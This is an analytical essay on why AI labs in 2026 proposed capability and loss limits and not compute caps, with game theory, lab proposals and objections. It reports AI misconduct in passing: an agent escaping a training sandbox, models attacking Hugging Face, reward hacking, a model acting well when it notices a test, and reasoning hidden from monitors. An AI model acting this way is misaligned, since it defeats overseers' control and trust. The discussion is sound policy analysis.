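If B has no limit, A gets 2 by staying unlimited and 0 by accepting a limit. If B accepts a limit, A gets 4 by staying unlimited and 3 by accepting. A is better off without a limit whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, both stay unlimited and get 2 each, although a shared limit would give them 3 each.

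A penalty for breaking the limit can solve the problem. If the penalty exceeds 1, a company no longer gains by cheating when its rival complies. It has to exceed 2 before a company would comply even if its rival didn't.

The companies might also keep the limit without a penalty if each threatens to race forever once the other cheats. A company that cheats gains 1 immediately, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and then loses 1 in every later round. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today, complying is worthwhile when

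δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. A company that expects the next model to settle the race for good will care little about later rounds, so it will be tempted to cheat. The threat also works only if each company can find out what the other is doing.

The table assumes that both companies prefer a shared limit to a race, perhaps because a race makes a disaster more likely. It also leaves out any third company that ignores the limit. If competition from a Chinese lab reduced the value of the shared limit from 3 to 1.5, A and B would both prefer to race.

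### Signals, deterrence and rivals' costs

Economists have described several other ways competition could affect a company's attitude to limits. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how education can inform employers about workers' ability even if it teaches them nothing. Education works as a signal if able workers can get it more easily than others.

Investors could learn about a company from a large data center in the same way. Suppose investors will pay $40 billion more for a company they believe is strong. A strong company that builds more than it needs loses only $20 billion, because it can fill much of the extra space, while a weak company would lose $60 billion. Only the strong company will build, so investors can tell the two apart. A cap on hardware would stop the strong company from showing its strength this way. Restraint can also be a signal. If a careless company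 would lose more from a delay than it would gain by looking careful, only companies that value safety will delay.

Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980) that an established company can discourage newcomers by building capacity in advance. An AI company that has already paid for its chips pays only the running costs to serve another customer, so a newcomer has to expect low prices. A cap on hardware would stop leading companies from building capacity to deter newcomers. But a cap that exempted existing data centers would protect those companies from newcomers while requiring them to give up little.

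Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), explained why a company might want a rule that raises its own costs. If a rule raises the market price by $5 and the company's own cost by $2, the company earns $3 more on each unit it still sells. Rules with fixed costs are especially useful to large companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million.

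This theory doesn't fit the fight over SB 1047 well. The bill's cost floor exempted small developers, so it would have burdened the largest companies without hurting their smaller rivals. The largest companies had little to gain from it, and most opposed it.

### What the labs proposed

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The payoff table predicts this choice for a company whose rivals have made no equally strong promise.

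In July, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Governments could then decide whether to use those tools to slow development.

Dario Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

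Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

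He did not want to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

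In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). That month Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the labs then agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

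On November 22, Jakub Pachocki proposed a more specific kind of limit alongside OpenAI's loss figures. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit was a successor to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expected major new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but he did not set the first limit there. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that OpenAI employees soon described the idea as something less than a specific proposal.

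Anthropic and OpenAI each published another proposal on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Acting alone, Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

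A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman called perplexity, which expresses pretraining loss on another scale, OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

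Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He agreed that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. According to 机器之心, he wanted labs to use loss as an early warning and to track a model's abilities once all its training was complete, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI was speeding up AI research.

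| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would have to comply | Is it a compute limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' petition, July | nothing yet | nobody yet | no |
| Amodei, September | the rate of AI progress | labs in democratic countries, later perhaps others | no |
| Pachocki, November | pretraining loss and other measures | labs that agree to it | only indirectly |
| Amodei, November | the speed of AI-driven AI development | companies covered by a new law | not necessarily |
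| Anthropic's own steps, November | the timing of one training run and the use of new models in research | Anthropic | no, but the delay postpones some use of compute |
| Altman and Brockman, November | how capable AI is relative to people | every frontier lab | no |
| Kaplan, December | AI progress, tracked with several measures | labs that agree to it | no |

The clearest compute limit in Amodei's plan applies to other countries. In his November summary, he includes keeping American export controls while seeking an agreement with China. He justifies this by the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first, but the controls also make it harder for Anthropic's Chinese competitors to get compute.

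### Why the labs would rather limit capability than compute

The labs have a good technical argument for their preference. As methods improve, a company can train a better model with the same compute, so a fixed cap becomes a less and less reliable measure of what models can do. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers a model's total training compute a much worse guide to its ability than the model's loss. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some of them were among the most capable in the world.

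This also makes secret projects easier. Some plans for an international slowdown assume that governments can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worries that if frontier models need so little compute, smaller clusters that nobody watches could soon train dangerous models too.

A limit on loss would work like a cap on pretraining compute that automatically gets stricter as training methods improve. For any given method, each level of loss corresponds to a certain amount of compute, and better methods reduce that amount. Suppose a company reaches the limit with 10^26 FLOP. If its methods become three times as efficient each year, it will need only about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same loss a year later, and about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same company could, after two years, train a model as good as one that takes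 9 × 10^26 FLOP today.

A loss limit is stricter than a compute cap in this respect, so wanting an easier rule doesn't fully explain the labs' preference. But a limit on capability lets labs keep using their chips. A lab that reached the limit could still serve customers with all its chips, make its models cheaper to run, and meet the minimum payments in its contracts.

A shared ceiling would still hurt the leading company, because its rivals could catch up. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, its unreleased November model scored 186.3, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the setup available to the public. OpenAI also has a stronger model that it has not released. The scores therefore give only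 limited support to the cynical view that OpenAI wants a ceiling because it is behind.

Several outside researchers would prefer to limit compute. Larsen and Dean propose capping the share of a lab's compute that goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and that governments should use the year to prepare stronger rules.

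Another option is a deployment lag, which makes a lab wait before it uses a new model for its own research. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued for blocking this internal use rather than moving compute away from research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a months-long lag, or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

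Anthropic's 14-day wait is very short. The company released a leading model about every seven or eight weeks from April to November 2026, so the wait would cover roughly a quarter of the time between models. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model during the wait, which is nearly as good as the new one.

Even these rules would require companies to report their compute. A lab could promise not to use a new model for research and then use it on chips that nobody was checking. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any plan for slowing down requires auditors to know how a company uses its compute. A company that accepted a limit on capability would therefore have to disclose much of what a government needs to enforce a compute cap.

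### Objections to loss as a measure

Pachocki had several reasons for choosing loss. It summarizes many abilities in one number, and it doesn't reach its limit as quickly as scores on ordinary tests do. It can also give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. And a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that may give a model dangerous habits.

Different labs' losses are hard to compare because loss is an average over tokens, and each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose OpenAI splits a text into 1,000 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.9, for a total of 900. If Anthropic splits the same text into 1,500 tokens and its model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 900 but the average is only 0.6. Davidmanheim complains that a simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. By the published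 figures, even the first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, far below the 0.68 to 0.70 at which Pachocki expects major new abilities.

An independent group could solve this problem fairly easily by giving every lab the same text and dividing each total by the number of characters instead of tokens. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think a third party could make a shared test without much trouble.

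It would be harder to stop companies from making their loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite.

A less obvious trick would also get around a limit. Suppose a company makes its model assign 5% of its probability to a meaningless symbol and reduces all the other probabilities in proportion. The model would still rank the real words in the same order, but its loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, so a true loss of 0.69 would appear as 0.74. An auditor who inspected the model could easily find this trick, but other cases would be less clear. Kaplan notes that a company might change how it ends a training run or train its model for a slightly different task, and either change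 could have an honest purpose.

Companies would have little reason not to do this, because customers don't pay for pretraining loss. If the limit applied to a finished model's test scores, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Kaplan considers this an important advantage of measuring capability after training.

A loss limit also doesn't account for improvements made after pretraining. It could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which had a higher loss but scored better on tests. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then help build even better models while the limit remained in force.

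Kaplan fears that the limit would make models more dangerous, because labs would put smaller pretrained models through much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan supports his argument with audits that scored four recent models for misbehavior, where lower scores mean less misbehavior.

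| Model, from smallest to largest | Misbehavior score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The larger models behaved better, but this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison also covers only four models, and they differ in more than their pretraining. Better pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan admits the problem but expects the AI systems that monitor other models to improve too.

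Companies could also keep discovering better methods while the limit stopped them from using those methods in larger models. If efficiency tripled each year, they could train nine times as efficiently after two years. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. A thief who stole the methods would not be bound by the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on better methods too. Lorica thinks the share of model development done by AI, and how well people monitor it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

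Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support even a simple loss limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. The limit would slow at least one part of AI development, and the labs could improve it later more easily than they could start from nothing.

### The 10^25 threshold and the charge of regulatory capture

While the labs were discussing voluntary limits, they also argued about a legal threshold. Anthropic proposed that large developers' duties start at 10^25 FLOP, which would cover some models that fall below the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

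A lower threshold would affect companies with much smaller budgets. If complying with the law cost $1 million per model, it would add 1% to the cost of a $100 million training run of 10^26 FLOP and 10% to the cost of a $10 million run of 10^25 FLOP.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to a 10^25 threshold in a draft federal bill. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia has a direct interest in the matter because it sells more chips if many companies train their own models.

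Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the companies those rules are supposed to control. Sacks made this accusation in October 2025 and said Anthropic was spreading fear to get its way. Amodei replied that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. In his September 2026 essay, he mentioned the accusation again and said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

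Whether a 10^25 threshold would raise rivals' costs depends on the rest of the law. If the duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as most of those in SB 53 do, a startup could cross the threshold without having to meet them, and the rule would mainly affect Anthropic and other large companies. Without a revenue test, the critics' case would be much stronger.

The 10^25 dispute is about a threshold that companies may cross, so we can infer little from Anthropic's position about whether it would accept a cap. A cap on single training runs might favor Anthropic, since it believes its training is more efficient than its competitors'. Kaplan still argued that training compute is a poor measure of capability, which makes it harder to explain all of Anthropic's proposals by its commercial interests.

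### Federal bills that would go further

Some members of Congress want much stricter limits, such as the pause on advanced AI development in the Sanders and Casar bill and the proposed moratorium on large data centers.

The two leading labs reject the idea behind such bills. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Both companies want development to continue under conditions, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would stop it before settling the conditions.

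A law that limited how fast AI may improve would be closer to what Amodei wants, since speed limits are one of his five principles. It would also solve the problem in the payoff table, because it could bind every American lab and punish those that cheated. But it would take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

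### Whether companies really resist limits

The proposals of 2026 are strong evidence that AI companies do not oppose every limit. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November are the best examples, because each company acted alone and its rivals could keep working. OpenAI said that it paused "at a real competitive cost". Publishing the loss figures also put each lab at a disadvantage, since it showed competitors how well the lab's pretraining was going.

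These sacrifices were small, however. In 2026 the loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.043 a year, so a six-week delay meant forgoing a reduction of about 0.005, less than half the difference between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model. Anthropic also had its own reason to wait, since it wanted better protection against theft of the model. A company can accept a delay like this and still resist a cap that would put it years behind.

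The labs have given up almost nothing so far under the larger proposals. These proposals depend on what other labs do, and OpenAI's includes no figure, no one to judge compliance and no penalty. Any company could publish a similar essay, so the essays are weak signals in Spence's terms. Leicht (2026) observes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that saying one wants to pace the frontier is much easier than defending one of the flawed ways of doing it.

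Accepting embedded evaluators is a more serious commitment. Anthropic has begun working with them, and OpenAI has promised to. An evaluator with an employee's access could reveal whether a lab was breaking its promises, which would make it easier for rivals to trust a shared limit. A lab that never intended to follow such a limit would have good reason to keep evaluators out.

The labs' proposals mostly fit their earlier resistance. Companies that expect to lose a race if they slow down alone would be expected to reject limits on themselves alone and ask for limits on everyone, and Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this. They also chose limits that would let them keep using their data centers, and OpenAI wants limits that can loosen over time. None of the labs has agreed to cap its total compute.

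OpenAI may soon have a chance to show how serious it is about limits. Its unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If the loss keeps falling by about 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. A common limit in that range would require OpenAI to hold back a model by spring 2027.
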